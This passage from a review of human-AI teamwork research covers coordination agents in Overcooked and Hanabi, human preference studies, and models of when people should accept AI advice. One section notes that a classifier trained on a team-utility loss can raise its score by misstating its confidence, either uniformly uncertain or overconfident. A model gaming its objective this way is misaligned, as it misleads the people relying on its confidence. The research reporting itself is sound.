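This objective includes no other partners, so it isn't obvious why it should help the agent work with strangers. The researchers explain this with a small game in which two players start on opposite sides of a grid and score when they stand on two different green squares. If the squares never move, self-play can settle on a rule such as "red goes up, blue goes down", which fails with a partner who learned the reverse. If the squares and starting positions change every game, the agent has no fixed route to memorise and is better off responding to where its partner goes.

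Agents trained this way earned 0.931 of the maximum reward with separately trained partners on a grid they had never seen, where a perfect player would have earned 0.955. When a second pair of squares also scored, their result on the standard grid dropped to 0.404, still above the 0.251 from fictitious co-play. Training in varied environments evidently removes arbitrary habits less well when a task has more equally good solutions.

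In the cooking game, 80 people played, 40 in Counter Circuit and 40 in Coordination Ring. The agent outscored fictitious co-play in kitchens it had never trained in, although it had trained in kitchens with the same walls and the equipment in different places. Fictitious co-play agents scored zero in all 100 newly generated kitchens, so practice with varied partners did not prepare them for new kitchen layouts.

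People scored higher still with an agent trained using E3T, although they rated it lower as a partner. E3T trains agents by self-play in the same kitchen used for testing. It adds randomness to the partner's actions and trains a second network to predict those actions.

Partners can also be made to behave differently without changing the kitchen. In *Shaping Zero-Shot Coordination via State Blocking*, training partners lose points for being in or near certain states, so they have to find another way to do the same job. In its simplest form, the partner's reward for reaching state $s'$ becomes

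$$\tilde R = R-\alpha\,\mathbb{1}[s'\in\tilde S]$$

where $\tilde S$ is the set of blocked states and $\alpha$ is the size of the penalty. The agent itself trains on the ordinary reward, partly with these partners and partly with copies of itself. In a study with 40 people, it had the highest scores in all five original layouts. Training took 30 million steps, compared with three billion for cross-environment cooperation, but the researchers trained and tuned their agents for each kitchen separately.

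### Varying partners and kitchens together

In the first attempt to combine varied partners with varied kitchens, the cross-environment cooperation researchers added E3T's random partner actions to their training. The average cross-play score in the five original kitchens fell from 130.51 to 28.21. The researchers suspected that training with noisy partners in constantly changing kitchens needed larger networks and more time.

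Zhang and colleagues later reported a combination that worked, which they call Cross-Environment Co-Play. They first trained agents by self-play across many generated kitchens and saved early, middle and late checkpoints. Six of these agents, at all three stages, became the frozen partners. A new agent then trained with them, again across many kitchens, to maximise

$$\mathbb{E}_{m\sim\mathcal{M},\,\pi_P\sim\mathcal{P}}\big[J_m(\pi_P,\pi_A)\big]-\lambda\,\mathbb{E}\big[-\log p(s_{t+1}\mid z_t,a_t)\big]$$

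The first term is the average return over kitchens $m$ and partners $\pi_P$. The second, weighted by $\lambda$, penalises the agent for failing to predict the next state, $s_{t+1}$, from its own action $a_t$ and its internal summary of the game so far, $z_t$. The next state depends partly on what the partner does, so the agent can't predict it well without learning something about the partner.

Zhang and colleagues found that $z_t$ contained such information. A simple classifier could use it to tell which training stage a partner came from, and the classifier became more accurate as the game went on. The agent also acted differently with different partners. In one Coordination Ring situation, the agent is holding an onion, and there is one onion in the nearer pot and two in the farther pot. With a well-trained partner, the agent tends to use the nearer pot, since the partner will probably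 add the last onion. With a poorly trained partner, it is more likely to go to the farther pot and complete the soup itself.

Agents trained across environments but without varied partners could still develop private conventions. In a simpler task where two players must meet at the same goal, these agents scored about half as much as the new agent when both the partner and the goal positions were unfamiliar.

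In the study with people, each of the 73 participants played one 200-step game with each of six agents, in random order, in either Counter Circuit or Coordination Ring. The new agent scored significantly higher on average than all five others, including fictitious co-play and cross-environment cooperation, although it had trained in neither kitchen. Zhang and colleagues present the human scores as bar charts with significance levels and no effect sizes, so the study gives stronger evidence for the ranking than for how much the combination adds.

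The appendix reports how differently the members of each training pool act in the same state, with zero meaning identical behaviour. Across the original layouts, the new method's pool averaged 0.299, fictitious co-play's averaged 0.309, and the most varied rival pool averaged 0.429. Greater variety among partners therefore can't explain why the new agent did better than those two methods. The changing kitchens and the prediction task are likelier reasons. Removing the prediction task lowered cross-play scores, but the researchers did not test that version with people.

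### Where people are still needed

In Overcooked, training has often worked without human data. Strouse and colleagues and Chaudhary and colleagues each compared their agents with one trained alongside a clone of human players, and their own agents did better. The later studies of varied kitchens and blocked states did not include a clone-trained agent, so nobody has tested these methods against one whose clone was built from a large set of recordings.

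Overcooked also suits this approach unusually well because its reward is known and fixed, and a computer can simulate billions of steps. Strouse and colleagues warn that their method may produce poor partners if people approach a task differently than its reward function implies. A pool of self-play agents will contain many conventions but may not include the ones people use. In Hanabi, for instance, agents trained only with each other made much less use of some hints that people rely on.

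Testing is harder to do without people, because scores with artificial partners can rank the methods wrongly. In the cross-play tests of *State Blocking*, averaged over Counter Circuit and Coordination Ring, fictitious co-play scored 136.5, cross-environment cooperation 113.5 and E3T 68. When 80 people played with agents in the same two kitchens in the cross-environment study, the order was reversed, with E3T doing best and fictitious co-play worst. Different teams trained the two sets of agents, which may explain part of the reversal.

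## What the team score leaves out

Even when an agent is tested with real people, the team score measures only how well the pair performs together. A pair can score well even if the person did nearly all the work or would not want to play with that agent again.

### Who did the work

In most Overcooked kitchens, a capable person can earn the shared reward while the agent stands idle. *Who is Helping Whom?* (Biswas, Palod and colleagues, 2025) proposes a measure of how much two players rely on each other, called constructive interdependence, which counts the times one player's action lets the other take an action that helps finish the task.

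The definition uses STRIPS, a notation for planning problems that dates from 1971. Each action $a$ has preconditions, $\text{pre}(a)$, which must be true before a player can take it, and effects, $\text{add}(a)$, which it makes true. Suppose player $j$ acts at step $t$ and player $i$ acts $k$ steps later. The two actions are interdependent if

$$\text{add}(a_j^{t})\subseteq\text{pre}(a_i^{t+k})$$

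To count as constructive, the pair of actions must also meet two conditions. The object must end up in a delivered soup, which is the goal here. The object must not return to the giver in the same state, or go to a receiver who has already held it in that state.

Suppose the person in Counter Circuit puts an onion on the central counter, which makes "onion on counter" true. A few steps later the agent picks it up from the other side, which it can do only because that condition is true. If the agent then puts the onion in a pot and one of them serves the soup, the handover counts as one constructive interdependence. If the agent had instead put the onion back and the person had cooked it, the handover would not count, because the onion would have returned to the person unchanged.

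The rule against loops can exclude actions that help. In a rescue task, a nurse might hand over a medical kit to free both hands, then take it back to treat a victim. Biswas and colleagues deal with this by making the reason for the transfer part of the kit's state, so someone has to decide beforehand which transfers are useful.

The researchers tested four agents with 31 students, after a pilot with five others. All four had trained with pools of varied partners. One used fictitious co-play, and the other three (COLE, MEP and HSP) used methods that build the pool or choose partners from it differently. An "offer" in the table is an action by the person that the agent could have built on, such as putting an onion on the counter.

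| Agent | Counter Circuit: score | Constructive interdependencies | Offers ignored | Forced Coordination: score | Constructive interdependencies | Offers ignored |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| COLE | 76.2 | 1.9 | 70% | 56.9 | 11.4 | 38% |
| MEP | 50.0 | 0.9 | 82% | 44.1 | 8.7 | 40% |
| HSP | 41.1 | 1.4 | 81% | 60.6 | 12.1 | 41% |
| Fictitious co-play | 22.6 | 1.0 | 98% | 35.3 | 7.1 | 37% |

In Counter Circuit, the team score correlated only weakly with constructive interdependence (r = 0.19). The correlation was strong in Forced Coordination (r = 0.81), but the layout almost guarantees this because every soup requires one player to pass three onions and a dish to the other, four handovers in all. At the usual 20 points a soup, the averages in the table work out to 3.9 to 4.0 handovers per soup in Forced Coordination and less than one in Counter Circuit, where players can choose whether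 to pass anything.

A low count of constructive interdependencies does not prove that a team is bad. Two cooks who each make their own soup and keep out of each other's way have a count of zero, and so does a pair with an idle agent. When the COLE and HSP agents played with copies of themselves in Counter Circuit, both earned 120 points, one with about ten constructive interdependencies and the other with about two.

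The ignored offers are better evidence of a problem, because the person has spent time on a handover that the agent didn't complete. The researchers also paired the agents with a partner scripted to put onions on the counter for them to cook. The fictitious co-play and HSP agents took none of the onions and scored zero, although one cook can make soup alone in that kitchen. The same agents scored points with a human partner who was willing to cook.

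The students seem not to have noticed how often the agents ignored them. Asked about Counter Circuit, they agreed slightly that their partner had responded to their attempts to work together (3.33 on a five-point scale) and had tried to work with them (3.31). Both averages were significantly above the neutral 3, though the tests treated 169 ratings from a few dozen people as independent. Biswas and colleagues take the mismatch as a warning against relying on questionnaires. The students may instead have counted working in parallel as cooperation, which the measure excludes.

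In a preliminary trial, the researchers added the measure to the training reward:

$$r=r_{\text{task}}+0.3\,r_{\text{teaming}}$$

where $r_{\text{teaming}}$ is the reward for constructive interdependence. Over 5 million steps, agents trained by three of the methods produced more and more constructive interdependencies, while agents trained on the task reward alone hardly changed. The task reward stayed about the same in both cases. So the extra handovers cost nothing, but they didn't produce more soup either. They would be worth having if they made the agents more responsive to people, and the researchers did not test the retrained agents with people.

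A task can also be designed to make each partner's contribution easier to see. In *Moving Out* (Kang, Lee and colleagues, 2026), two players carry furniture-like objects through a simulated space with realistic physics. One player can move a small object, two can move a medium one more efficiently, and a large one requires both players. The benchmark reports waiting time as well as how much of the task the pair completed.

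### Preferences in Hanabi

In Hanabi, a player has a harder time making up for a weak partner, because the pair has to exchange hints to score well. But people can still score well with an agent they dislike.

An early study, *Evaluation of Human-AI Teams for Learned and Rule-Based Agents in Hanabi* (Siu, Peña and colleagues, 2021), had twenty-nine people each play three games with SmartBot, which follows hand-written rules, and three with an agent trained by other-play, the method that shuffles the colours to prevent arbitrary signals. Nobody told them which agent was which. The researchers expected the learned agent to score higher and be better liked. Scores did not differ significantly (p = .71), and people preferred SmartBot on every question, including those about trust, reliability and understanding, except the one about mental workload.

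A sample of 29 is too small to show that the two agents were equally good. But some players preferred the agent they scored worse with. Three people scored 24 of the 25 possible points in a game with the learned agent. Over three games they totalled 57, 68 and 70 points with it, compared with 28, 48 and 35 with SmartBot. All three gave SmartBot the strongest preference the scale allowed.

Experienced players disliked the learned agent most, rating it much lower than novices did on teamwork and comfort. The two groups rated SmartBot about the same. Some players found the learned agent undemanding only because they had given up on working with it. One said, "At this point, I don't know what the point is," after the agent failed to act on several hints.

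Four years later, much the same team looked for properties of an agent that would predict such reactions before anyone played with it. In *In Pursuit of Predictive Models of Human Preferences Toward AI Teammates* (Siu, Peña and colleagues, 2025), 241 people each played four games with one of eight agents and four with another. The first game with each agent was practice. Afterwards they rated each agent on six statements, such as "I understand the bot's intentions", and the researchers added up the responses to get a teamwork rating.

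The researchers measured the agents separately, in games between AI agents. Some measures were ordinary scores. Others described the pattern of an agent's moves. The variety of its moves, for instance, is the entropy

$$H=-\sum_x p(x)\log p(x)$$

where $p(x)$ is the share of its moves that were of type $x$. Entropy is zero for an agent that always does the same thing and highest for one that uses all 20 types of move equally often. Instantaneous coordination is the mutual information between one player's move and the partner's next move, or how much knowing the first helps to predict the second. The researchers also counted plain errors, such as discarding a card when the hints had already shown that it was playable.

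The table gives each measure's correlation with the teamwork rating. One of the eight agents chose its moves at random. Because it was so unlike the others, the researchers calculated each correlation with and without it.

| Measure | Without the random agent | With it |
|---|---|---|
| Final score with the person | 0.20 | 0.35 |
| Score with a copy of itself | 0.17 | 0.45 |
| Score with agents from other runs of the same training method | 0.23 | not available |
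| Score with agents of other kinds | 0.05 (not significant) | 0.37 |
| Variety of moves | 0.30 | −0.09 (not significant) |
| Variety of move-and-reply pairs | 0.23 | 0.47 |
| Instantaneous coordination (fitted with a curve) | 0.33 | 0.52 |
| How far each move has one fixed meaning | −0.22 | −0.03 (not significant) |
| Discarding a card known to be playable | −0.20 | −0.45 |
| Playing a card known to be playable | 0.17 | 0.42 |

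Only instantaneous coordination and the variety of move-and-reply pairs predict better than the final score in both columns, and none of the measures predicts much. A correlation of 0.33 accounts for about 11% of the variation in ratings, and the final score's 0.20 for about 4%.

These correlations are weak evidence about agents in general, even with 241 participants. Every measure except the final score has a single value per agent, so the first column depends on only seven agents, or five for scores between training runs. The small p-values come from hundreds of individual ratings and can't show that the pattern would hold for other agents. Many of the measures also rise and fall together, so the researchers couldn't work out which ones matter. The paper also gives two different figures for move-and-reply pairs, 0.23 in its main table and 0.32 in its appendix.

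Judging a training method by a single run is similarly risky, because that run may turn out unusually well or badly. Zhang and colleagues reduced this risk in their Overcooked study by giving each participant an agent drawn at random from eight runs of each method.

The comparison with the final score is also uneven, because that score comes from one person's three games and depends partly on the luck of the deal, while the other measures are averages over many games. When Siu and colleagues compared scores with people by agent, the pattern was similar to that of the ratings. The agents trained by off-belief learning, a method whose simplest version relies on the facts of the game and uses no conventions, scored higher with people than the other-play agent did, and people liked them more. So the 2021 result did not reflect a general dislike of learned agents. The study therefore shows that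 one person's score is a poor guide to that person's opinion, but not that an agent's average score with people is a worse guide than its behaviour with other AI agents.

Siu and colleagues hope that such measures can eventually help shape training rewards. But the random agent had the most varied moves and the lowest ratings, so an agent rewarded for variety alone would learn to play badly. The measure of plain errors looks safer, but the data contain very few of them. The researchers estimate that discarding known playable cards one percentage point more often would lower the rating by 9 points out of 35. Apart from the random agent, no agent made this mistake in more than about 0.5% of its moves, so the estimate extends well beyond what they observed.

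People could press a button when the agent's last move seemed questionable, and this gave the study its most direct evidence about errors. The hints had already shown that the card was unplayable in 43% of the plays people flagged, and the card was known to be playable in 13% of the discards they flagged. Such moves are rare in games between AI agents, so people evidently notice them.

### The same agent at human speed

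Unlike a person, a program can act on every frame of a game. In *Temporal Alignment Impacts Human–AI Collaboration in a Cooperative Task*, Roessling, McDonald and Gonzalez (2026) varied only the speed of an Overcooked agent trained by self-play. In the first study, the agent acted once per frame. In the second, it waited between actions for intervals sampled from recordings of people playing together.

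After exclusions, 91 people played with the fast agent, 85 played with the slowed agent, and 62 pairs of people played with each other. Everyone played 20 episodes. The researchers also paired the agent with itself at each speed. They then compared the mixed team's deliveries, $X_{HC}$, with those of the better of the two unmixed teams:

$$\hat p=\frac{X_{HC}}{\max(X_H,X_C)}$$

Here $X_H$ is the result for two people and $X_C$ is the result for two copies of the agent. With the fast agent, $\hat p$ was 0.13, so a mixed team delivered about an eighth as much as two fast agents. It also delivered less than two people did. With the slowed agent, $\hat p$ was 0.75.

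Most of that rise probably comes from the baseline, because slowing the agent also slowed the two-agent team, which then performed no better than two people. Mixed teams still did significantly worse than either kind of unmixed team. Roessling and colleagues conclude that matching the agent's speed to the person's did not improve overall team performance.

The division of work did change, though the number of soups alone would not show it. With the fast agent, people did more than the agent at every stage: filling pots, putting soup in dishes and delivering it. So an agent that was extremely productive with its own copy contributed less than a much slower human partner. With the slowed agent, clearer roles emerged. The agent concentrated on onions, and people concentrated on dishes and deliveries. An index of how evenly the two shared the work rose from 1.27 to 1.39 (p < .001).

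The researchers point out that the fast agent had trained only with a partner that acted as often as it did. A person would hardly ever have moved by comparison, so the agent's poor performance may be another case of failure in unfamiliar states, which training with partners of different speeds might fix. The published results don't include participants' answers to a questionnaire about their teammate, so we don't know whether they preferred the slower agent.

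Matching the average human pace may not be enough, because a pause can convey information. In *Rational Use of Time for Social Coordination in Humans and AI* (2026), people drew reasonable conclusions from a partner's timing and expected the partner to do the same. Some of the language models tested did as well as people. An agent that pauses for randomly sampled intervals matches the human pace on average, but its pauses carry no information, so a person who interprets one as hesitation will be misled.

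### When a preference carries information

One objection to this focus on preferences, raised by Siu and colleagues, is that people may simply want a teammate who helps them do better. They often do. In *Partially Observable Zero-shot coordination by Predicting Intention of Partner* (2026), 66 people played with three agents. One averaged 476 points, against 370 and 356 for the others, and 73% of the players ranked it first. If a score captures everything at stake, it should matter more than preferences. For example, a patient has little reason to care whether the doctor enjoyed using a program that prevented a wrong diagnosis.

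The score in a study covers a few games with people who agreed to play. Outside a study, someone who finds an agent exasperating can stop using it or ignore what it does. The Hanabi player who saw no point in giving more hints had already begun to do so. That reaction can help predict how the team will perform later, even if the score so far is good. The score also leaves out the effort a person puts into working around a partner.

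Preferences are informative when they respond to something that affects the result or the burden on the person. Attig, Wiebel-Herboth and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Successful Cooperation in Human-AI Teamwork*, base a questionnaire on a theory of joint activity, in which partners need shared knowledge and the ability to predict and redirect each other. A person who can't predict an agent can't plan around it, so a low rating for predictability points to a practical problem. Some complaints can also be checked. Zhang and colleagues asked players whether the agent's behaviour was frustrating, which a recording of the game can't settle, but they also asked whether it "frequently got in my way", which a recording could confirm or refute.

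The objection button in the 2025 Hanabi study shows the limits of such checks. People were right when they objected to a card that the hints had ruled out. The other objections, more than half of those to played cards and most of those to discards, are harder to interpret. The agent may have broken a convention the person relied on, which is a real coordination failure, or made a good move that the person did not understand. Siu and colleagues suggest training agents to avoid moves that merely look like mistakes, or explaining them beforehand. Avoiding these moves could lower the score, while explaining them would let the team keep the benefit.

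Other preferences are matters of taste, or of opinion about AI. Attig and colleagues had 94 students play Hanabi with a person and two artificial agents. After the games, they told the students which partner was human, and then collected the ratings, so a higher rating for the human could partly reflect the students' opinions of AI. An agent trained directly on people's judgments would learn such attitudes along with the useful information. Users of AI assistants also sometimes prefer the worse answer.

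The wish to control a partner can be either. McDonald and Gonzalez (2025), in *Controllable Complementarity*, trained an Overcooked agent with extra rewards for filling pots, putting soup in dishes and delivering it. The size of each reward varied at random from episode to episode, and the agent could observe the current settings:

$$r'=R+\sum_k\psi_k(s,a\mid\omega_k)$$

where $R$ is the ordinary shared reward and the setting $\omega_k$ determines how much the agent gains or loses from behaviour $k$. One agent thus learned many ways of dividing the work, and a person could later choose among them by encouraging or discouraging each behaviour. People rated the agent as more effective and more enjoyable when they had this control. If knowing that the agent will handle the onions helps a person plan, the preference carries information, and the team's score should eventually reflect it. If the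 person just likes being in charge, the score may never change.

Kulveit, Leech and colleagues (2026), in *AI Evaluation Should Work With Humans*, propose measuring task performance, effects on the person and the fluency of the collaboration separately, which would at least make such cases visible. (They also cite the 2021 Hanabi study as evidence of creative breakthroughs between people and AI, but that study does not report any.) Taste may still deserve its own weight. McDonald and Gonzalez note that all-AI teams already outperform people at a number of tasks. When little is at stake, a person's enjoyment may be the main reason to include them.

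## The expected utility of a person who can accept or reject advice

The team score in Overcooked counts soups but not the person's effort. Effort matters more when an AI system only gives advice, because the person can either take the advice or spend time doing the task alone. Bansal, Nushi and colleagues (2020), in *Is the Most Accurate AI the Best Teammate?*, worked out the expected utility of such a team, taking into account correct answers, errors and effort. They argue that the most accurate AI does not always maximise this expected team utility.

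### When to accept

The AI in their account is a classifier. Given a case, such as a loan application, it recommends a label with a confidence $p$, its estimate of the probability that the label is right. The person can then accept, which means handing in the AI's label and takes no effort, or solve, which means ignoring the recommendation and working the case out alone. The effort of solving subtracts $\lambda$ from the person's utility, and solving gives the right answer with probability $a$. A correct answer earns 1 and a wrong one loses $\beta$, which is at least 1.

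| | Final answer correct | Final answer wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Person accepts | $1$ | $-\beta$ |
| Person solves | $1-\lambda$ | $-\beta-\lambda$ |

If the AI's confidence is accurate, the two options are worth, on average,

$$U_{\text{accept}}=p-(1-p)\beta=(1+\beta)p-\beta$$

$$U_{\text{solve}}=a-(1-a)\beta-\lambda=(1+\beta)a-\beta-\lambda$$

Accepting is at least as good as solving when

$$p\ \ge\ a-\frac{\lambda}{1+\beta}$$

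If effort carries no penalty, the person should accept advice only when the AI is at least as reliable as they are. A larger penalty for effort lowers this reliability threshold, and a larger penalty for errors raises it back towards $a$.

Suppose a person is right 90% of the time, with $\beta=1$ and $\lambda=0.1$. The threshold for accepting advice is 0.85, and the expected utility of solving alone is $1.8-1-0.1=0.7$. If the AI is 80% accurate and gives a confidence of 0.8 on every case, the person never accepts its advice, so the team's expected utility stays at 0.7.

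Now suppose a second AI is certain and always right on half the cases, and has a confidence of 0.55 on the rest, so it is only 77.5% accurate overall. But the person accepts its advice on the certain half, earning 1 each time, and solves the other half themselves, earning 0.7 each time, so the team averages 0.85.

The second AI's errors don't lower the team's expected utility because they all fall on cases that the person solves anyway. Extra accuracy on those cases wouldn't raise it either. If the AI were 80% accurate on the uncertain half, it would be 90% accurate overall, but the team's expected utility would still be 0.85. So accuracy does no harm in itself. Designers face a trade-off only when a model has to give up accuracy on some cases to gain it on others.

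### From utility to training loss

Classifiers usually train on log loss, $-\log q$, where $q$ is the probability that the classifier gave to the true label. Log loss rewards improvement on every case. Bansal and colleagues replaced it with the negative of the team's utility:

$$\psi=\begin{cases}(1+\beta)q-\beta & \text{if } p\ge a-\frac{\lambda}{1+\beta}\\[4pt](1+\beta)a-\beta-\lambda & \text{otherwise}\end{cases}$$

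The AI then learns a best response to an imaginary person who follows the acceptance rule. This person is the human model, like the behaviour clone in Overcooked, but the researchers wrote the rule by hand instead of fitting it to recordings.

The second line of the formula contains neither $p$ nor $q$, which makes the loss hard to optimise. In the main experiments, $a=1$, $\beta=1$ and $\lambda=0.5$, so the threshold is 0.75 and solving is worth 0.5. With two possible labels, the utility is therefore 0.5 whenever $q$ lies between 0.25 and 0.75. Training adjusts the classifier's weights in whichever direction lowers the loss, but where the utility is constant, no small adjustment lowers it. A newly initialised classifier has low confidence in almost all its predictions, so its loss never changed. The researchers solved this by starting from a classifier that had already finished training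 on log loss.

They tested the method on two synthetic datasets and four real ones. The table shows the results for linear classifiers, averaged over 50 splits of the data. "Expected utility" is the average of $\psi$, and "actual payoff" is calculated by applying the payoff table to the answers the team would have given.

| Dataset | Accuracy with log loss | Change | Expected utility with log loss | Change | Actual payoff with log loss | Change |
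|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Credit risk (FICO) | 0.729 | −0.247 | 0.487 | +0.013 | 0.575 | −0.075 |
| German credit | 0.754 | −0.015 | 0.529 | 0 | 0.594 | −0.019 |
| Hospital deaths (MIMIC) | 0.881 | −0.004 | 0.694 | +0.066 | 0.800 | −0.035 |
| Recidivism | 0.669 | −0.170 | 0.485 | +0.015 | 0.520 | −0.020 |
| Moons (synthetic) | 0.885 | −0.020 | 0.687 | +0.079 | 0.790 | −0.006 |
| Scenario1 (synthetic) | 0.858 | −0.165 | 0.524 | +0.102 | 0.593 | +0.061 |

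Compared with the original classifier, expected utility rose on five datasets, but the team's actual payoff fell on all four real ones. The actual payoff also fell with small neural networks. On credit risk and recidivism, the new expected utility was 0.500, the same as for the person alone. The credit-risk classifier had learned to be uncertain about every case, so the person would solve them all.

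Bansal and colleagues attribute the conflict to a known problem in machine learning, that improving one measure of a model doesn't necessarily improve another. They ruled out poor optimisation as the whole explanation, because the conflict persisted when they searched exhaustively through simple two-feature classifiers.

The formula points to a more specific cause. It scores an accepted case by the probability $q$, not by whether the answer was right. Suppose a classifier is 80% confident and right 80% of the time. With $\beta=1$, accepting its labels earns $0.8-0.2=0.6$ on average. But $\psi$ is 0.6 when the label is right and −0.6 when it is wrong, which averages only 0.36, less than the 0.5 for solving. The classifier can raise its score by lowering its confidence so that the person solves the case, or by reporting 100% confidence while still being right 80% of the time. Such overconfidence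 undermines the acceptance rule, which relies on $p$ being accurate.

When the exhaustive search maximised the actual payoff, the gain was 0.068 on Scenario1, a dataset the researchers built to illustrate their point, and 0.034 on Moons. The gain was 0.007 on recidivism and 0.005 on hospital deaths. The two credit datasets showed small losses, which the researchers attributed to overfitting. The arithmetic proves that the most accurate AI can be the wrong teammate, but choosing a different one gained almost nothing on these real datasets.

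### Confidence that the person can use

The acceptance rule requires calibrated confidence, meaning that an AI should be right in 80% of the cases it marks as 80% certain. Many AI systems are overconfident. *Learning to Trust* (Li and Steyvers, 2026) tested whether people can learn to correct for this. Two hundred people watched a brief animation of coloured dots, saw the AI's answer about which colour had more dots, and judged whether that answer was right. The colours were equally common, so the AI's stated confidence was the only clue.

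With an overconfident AI, people's judgments improved from 55% correct in the first ten trials to 87% in the last ten, about the same as with the standard AI (86%). Li and Steyvers describe the correction as

$$\log\frac{v}{1-v}=b+w\log\frac{p}{1-p}$$

where $v$ is how reliable the person takes the AI to be, $b$ is their general trust in it, and $w$ is how strongly they respond to its confidence. People adjusted $b$ and $w$ after each trial. They had more trouble when high confidence meant that the AI was probably wrong, and 44% of the people in that group failed to learn the pattern. Everyone got feedback within seconds, whereas a loan officer may wait years to find out whether a borrower defaults.

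Even perfect calibration can leave the person badly informed, because it only holds on average across cases. An AI that reports 80% confidence might be right 90% of the time when the person feels sure and 70% when they don't. *Human-Aligned Calibration for AI-Assisted Decision Making* (2023) proves that, for some distributions of cases, a rational person can't always decide optimally using calibrated confidence. It proposes aligning the AI's confidence with the person's own. Roughly, this means an outcome should never be less likely when both of them are more confident in it.

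Corvelo Benz and Gomez Rodriguez (2025), in *Human-Alignment Influences the Utility of AI-assisted Decision Making*, tested this idea in a card game with 703 people. Players saw 21 cards from a pile of 65 and guessed the colour of a card drawn from the pile. They then saw a calibrated AI's probability that the card was red, and could change their guess. The researchers varied alignment by biasing which cards people saw. When the first guess was poor, players in the better-aligned groups ended up with the best guess at least 15 percentage points more often. Some of this difference may be because the AI disagreed with first guesses more often in those groups, which gave people more chances to correct themselves. Adjusting the AI's confidence in the least aligned group helped by only about 2 points.

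A person most needs an AI's confidence to be reliable when the two disagree, but it can be close to useless in those cases. In *AI, Take the Wheel*, Gor, Sung and colleagues (2026) ran trivia tournaments in which 23 experienced players worked with 16 AI agents. The agents were built on models such as GPT-4.1 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which are now well behind the best. When the players and an AI gave different answers, using the AI's confidence to choose between the answers did little better than chance.

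### How people rely on advice

In Shaw and Nave (2026), *Thinking—Fast, Slow, and Artificial*, 359 people tried to solve seven puzzles that each have a tempting wrong answer. Two thirds of them could consult a chatbot. Hidden instructions made it give the right answer on about half the puzzles and the tempting wrong one on the rest. People who consulted it followed 92.7% of its right answers and 79.8% of its wrong ones. Accuracy was 45.8% without the chatbot, 71.0% on puzzles where it was set to be right, and 31.5% where it was set to be wrong.

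Shaw and Nave call this "cognitive surrender", but following a wrong answer doesn't necessarily break the acceptance rule. The chatbot was right about half the time, slightly more often than people were on their own. Someone who couldn't tell its good answers from its bad ones should therefore have accepted them all, even if solving the problems took no time or effort. *A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance* (2024) distinguishes between the loss from relying on an AI too much or too little overall and the loss from failing to tell when the AI is more likely to be right than the person. Much of the loss in this experiment looks like the second kind. The chatbot also raised people's confidence by 11.7 points out of 100, which would give them less reason to check its answers.

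*AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"* (Marcoccia, Quattrociocchi and Capraro, 2026) gives stronger evidence of over-reliance, from five experiments with 3,132 people. The questions were about small visual details in films, chosen so that the AI's advice was almost always wrong. In one experiment, some participants gained 10 cents for a correct answer, lost 10 cents for a wrong one, and got nothing for declining to answer. This corresponds to $\beta=1$ with a third option worth zero, so answering earns money on average only if the answer is more likely right than wrong.

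Among people playing for money, those without AI declined 21% of the questions and those with it declined 2%. Correctness was 33% without AI and 17% with it. At 17%, people lose more than six cents per answer on average. Average confidence was 37.7 out of 100 without AI and 73.5 with it. Money made people somewhat more careful. They asked for advice on 4.93 of the six questions, compared with 5.44 when nothing was at stake. In a later experiment, the researchers reminded people of the stakes before every question, but those with AI still declined only 8% of the questions, while those without it declined 41%. The researchers had picked questions the AI would fail, and participants had no way of knowing this, so these results are weak evidence of how often people are misled by an AI of ordinary reliability.

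Experience only partly protects people from wrong advice. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in clinical reasoning, describes an experiment in which 27 radiologists rated mammograms with suggestions from a simulated AI. The first ten suggestions were correct, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong. When the suggestion was wrong, correct ratings fell from about 80% to 20% among inexperienced radiologists, and from 82% to 46% among the most experienced.

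People also reject advice they should take. Gor and colleagues' trivia players missed 3.9% of their opportunities to adopt a correct AI answer, and gave up a correct answer for a wrong one in 1.7%. They failed to switch to the right answer most often, 64.5% of the time, when one of their two AI teammates agreed with their mistake. *The Best Decisions Are Not the Best Advice* (Grand-Clément and Pauphilet, 2022) cites a field experiment in which merchants overrode 71% of a tool's recommendations, which reduced profitability by almost 6%.

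Effort seems to matter in the way the rule predicts. According to *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness*, a review of medical education, users defer to an AI more when its output is harder to verify. *Hallucinations in Organization-backed AI advisors* (2026) finds that the more reliable ways of changing people's behaviour are those that make checking easier, such as giving sources. Explanations may only make an answer feel complete, and in one diagnostic study a general warning that ChatGPT can make mistakes had no effect. Designers also can't count on doubt to make people check. In *Metacognition and Confidence Dynamics in Advice Taking from Generative AI* (2025), people's confidence in themselves or in the system did not predict how often they verified its answers. In Bansal and colleagues' account, the person either accepts the label unexamined or starts from scratch, so an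 easy check would need its own row in the payoff table.

### When the person's accuracy varies

Bansal and colleagues assume that the person is equally accurate on every case. If accuracy varies, the rule needs a separate $a$ for each case, and the AI is most useful where that $a$ is low. People already act somewhat like this. In *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (2026), 27 participants whose first answer differed from the AI's switched to its answer 81.8% of the time when they were least confident and 35.9% when they were most confident. But the AI can also change people's confidence. *As Confidence Aligns* (2025) reports that seeing an AI's confidence pulled people's own confidence towards it without making them more accurate, which left most of them worse at judging their own reliability.

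Amin, Yin and Khanna (2026), in *Align When They Want, Complement When They Need!*, built varying confidence into the training of the AI. Their simulated person keeps their own answer when confident. Otherwise, the person takes the AI's answer with probability

$$r=1-D$$

where $D$ is how often the AI contradicts the person on cases where the person is confident. An AI that often disagrees with people when they feel sure therefore loses influence on the cases where they need help.

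The researchers tested several AIs on photographs of dog breeds and everyday objects, using human answers and confidence estimated from 4,644 annotations. Working alone, the simulated person was right 65.1% of the time.

| AI | Accuracy alone | Accuracy of the team |
|---|---|---|
| Trained for its own accuracy | 69.9% | 69.1% |
| Trained only for cases where people are unsure | 61.0% | 70.0% |
| Trained for the team's accuracy | 65.0% | 70.9% |
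| Two specialised models, using the more confident one | 82.6% | 75.1% |

The AI trained for the team was almost five points less accurate than the standard one, but its team did 1.8 points better. This supports Bansal and colleagues' claim, but only for simulated people who follow the rule that the training assumed. The researchers also stopped training early, at about human accuracy, so that the person could still contribute. The pair of specialised models was the most accurate AI, and its team did best.

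One of those two models trains on people's own answers, including their mistakes, so that it will agree with them when they are confident. This is harmless in the simulation because a confident person ignores the AI anyway. A real person might take the agreement as confirmation and stop looking for another answer, just as the players studied by Gor and colleagues held on to wrong answers that an AI had agreed with.

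### From one decision to many

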